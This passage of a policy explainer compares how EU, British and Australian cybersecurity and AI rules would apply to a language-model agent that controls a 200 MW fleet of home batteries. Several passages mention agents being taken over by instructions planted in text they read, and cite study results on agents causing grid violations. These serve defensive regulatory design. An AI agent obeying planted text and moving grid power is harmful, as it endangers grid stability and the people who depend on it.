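An agent already in service on the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, particularly if the new one behaves differently.

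### What do the EU's cybersecurity rules add?

The aggregator's first duties start before 2027, under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. NIS2 generally covers companies that provide aggregation, demand response or energy storage if they have at least 50 employees, or both annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline, so a company needs to check the current law in every country where it operates.

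NIS2 requires companies to assess their risks, manage their suppliers, control access, plan for emergencies and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. It does not mention language model agents, but these requirements would all cover an agent that can command batteries, because it would be part of the company's systems. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable if the company fails to carry them out.

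Under NIS2, a company has 24 hours after a significant incident to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and one month after that notification to send a final report. The AI Act will add a deadline for high-risk systems, which is two days if a malfunction seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The two laws cover slightly different events. NIS2 covers incidents that compromise data, systems or services, so an agent taken over by planted text would clearly count, but one that misread a price might not, even if it moved a lot of power.

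The EU also has a cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows, Regulation 2024/1366, which has been in force since June 2024 and introduces its duties in stages. National authorities identify the companies whose failure would have a high or critical impact on those flows. These companies must assess their risks regularly, meet common security requirements, and report an attack within four hours of learning that it is serious enough to require a report.

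A 200 MW aggregator is unlikely to reach that level alone. Grid operators in continental Europe keep reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, 15 times as much. The level would be easier to reach if many aggregators depended on the same supplier, and the code can also apply to critical information technology providers.

### How do Britain and Australia differ?

Great Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act. Ofgem, its energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance recommends clear responsibility for each AI system, an assessment of its risks, and staff with the skills to supervise it. It creates no new duties. Ofgem says existing licence conditions and cybersecurity, data protection and consumer law already apply when a company uses AI.

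Britain has paid more attention than the US to companies that control many small loads. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, brings large load controllers under the country's main cybersecurity regulations, with a threshold of 300 MW. The Energy Act 2023 also lets the government create a licence for companies that control household devices, and the government has proposed one that would include smaller companies.

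Whether a battery fleet falls under a rule can depend on how the rule measures control. A fleet with a rated power of 200 MW can switch from charging at 200 MW to supplying 200 MW, which changes the grid's balance by 400 MW. An aggregator that looks only at rated power could conclude too quickly that it is below a 300 MW threshold.

Australia relies on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires operators of critical assets to run a risk management programme. They must also report a cyberattack within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, or within 72 hours if the effect is smaller. In electricity, the Act covers networks that serve at least 100,000 customers, and generating stations of 30 MW or more that connect to a wholesale market. It is unclear whether the Act would cover an aggregator that controls 40,000 home batteries, because they don't fit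 the term "generating station" well. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relies mainly on existing laws, after earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI.

### What would a 200 MW aggregator have to do?

A hypothetical independent aggregator manages 40,000 home batteries of 5 kW each. It has 60 employees, annual turnover of €20 million and no power plants of its own. It has built an agent on a commercial language model in the cloud. The agent reads market notices and customers' messages, and sets the batteries' charging every five minutes. A conventional program limits the total charging power and how fast it can change.

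| Place | Security duties | Rules for the agent | Reporting a serious cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | None under the CIP standards; market rules, contracts and state law apply | Voluntary joint guidance | No CIP deadline |
| EU | NIS2 applies; the electricity code only if an authority identifies the company | AI Act from 2 December 2027, if the agent is a safety component | 24 hours for the first warning |
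| Great Britain | Probably below the 300 MW threshold; a load control licence may add duties | Ofgem's guidance, which is not binding | No deadline under the Bill if below the threshold |
| Australia | Uncertain, because the law refers to generating stations | Voluntary joint guidance | 12 hours if the law applies |

In the EU, the company's size brings it under NIS2, so its security measures would already have to cover the agent and its cloud provider. The company should also record why it believes the agent is or is not a safety component. The conventional program that limits the batteries supports the argument that the agent is not one. If the company later removed that program and relied on the agent to stay within the limits, the agent would take over a safety function and probably become high-risk.

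The company risks a larger fine under NIS2 than under the AI Act. For a small or medium-sized company, the AI Act caps the fine for breaking the high-risk requirements at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For this company, the cap is €600,000. NIS2 requires member states to allow fines of up to at least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for a company of this class.

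Small changes to the business could change what regulators require. In Britain, another 20,000 batteries would take the fleet to 300 MW. An EU company running the same fleet with 40 employees and turnover of €8 million would usually be outside NIS2, because the directive's size thresholds are based on staff and finances, not megawatts.

Following the joint guidance would prepare the company for most of these outcomes. The company would give the agent its own identity, keep its logs, test new model versions before use, and have a fixed charging schedule ready in case the agent failed. These steps would produce much of the evidence the laws require, but they would not prove compliance with any of them.

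### Should the rules be tighter?

The best argument for tighter rules is that today's thresholds apply to each company separately. Suppose eight US aggregators each control 190 MW and all use the same agent from one provider. A single faulty update could affect 1,520 MW, above the level at which NERC treats a control centre as medium-impact, yet neither the aggregators nor the provider would have any CIP duties. The 2026 audits found the same weakness among registered companies.

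Voluntary advice is also least effective where it is most needed. A careful aggregator will pay for independent meters, testing and staff who can run the fleet by hand. A competitor that skips these safeguards can charge customers less, and other grid users bear part of the cost of a failure. Binding minimum requirements would remove that price advantage.

Opponents also have good reasons for concern, because detailed rules become outdated quickly. Companies have used cloud services for many years, yet the CIP standards still have no clear route for them. A standard written for the agents of 2026 might be just as outdated by the time it took effect. Rules can also push small companies out of the market. If only three aggregators could afford to comply, more batteries would depend on each one's software, so a single fault could affect more of them at once.

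A single cyber incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Staff have to write these reports while restoring service. A separate report for AI incidents would add to their work, and in the first hours it may be unclear whether the agent caused the problem.

Alrich's proposal to keep agents away from control altogether would be simple to enforce. It makes sense for the bulk grid, where one wrong command can black out a city, but it is harder to justify for home batteries. Xia's agents rarely caused a violation, and never a large one, while a simple script that a ban on language models would still allow trusted false data and approved every unsafe request.

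Regulators could base rules on how much power a system can move, and how fast, whatever software it runs. For example, they could require any company that can switch more than a set number of megawatts to limit the speed of its changes, keep a local fallback and disclose the suppliers it relies on. The same rule would cover an agent, an optimisation program and a badly set timer, and would avoid the argument over what counts as AI or as a safety component. Agents that read free text would still need a few requirements specific to language models because, unlike optimisation programs and timers, they can follow instructions planted in that text. These could include keeping a record of what the agent read and testing it again whenever the model changes.
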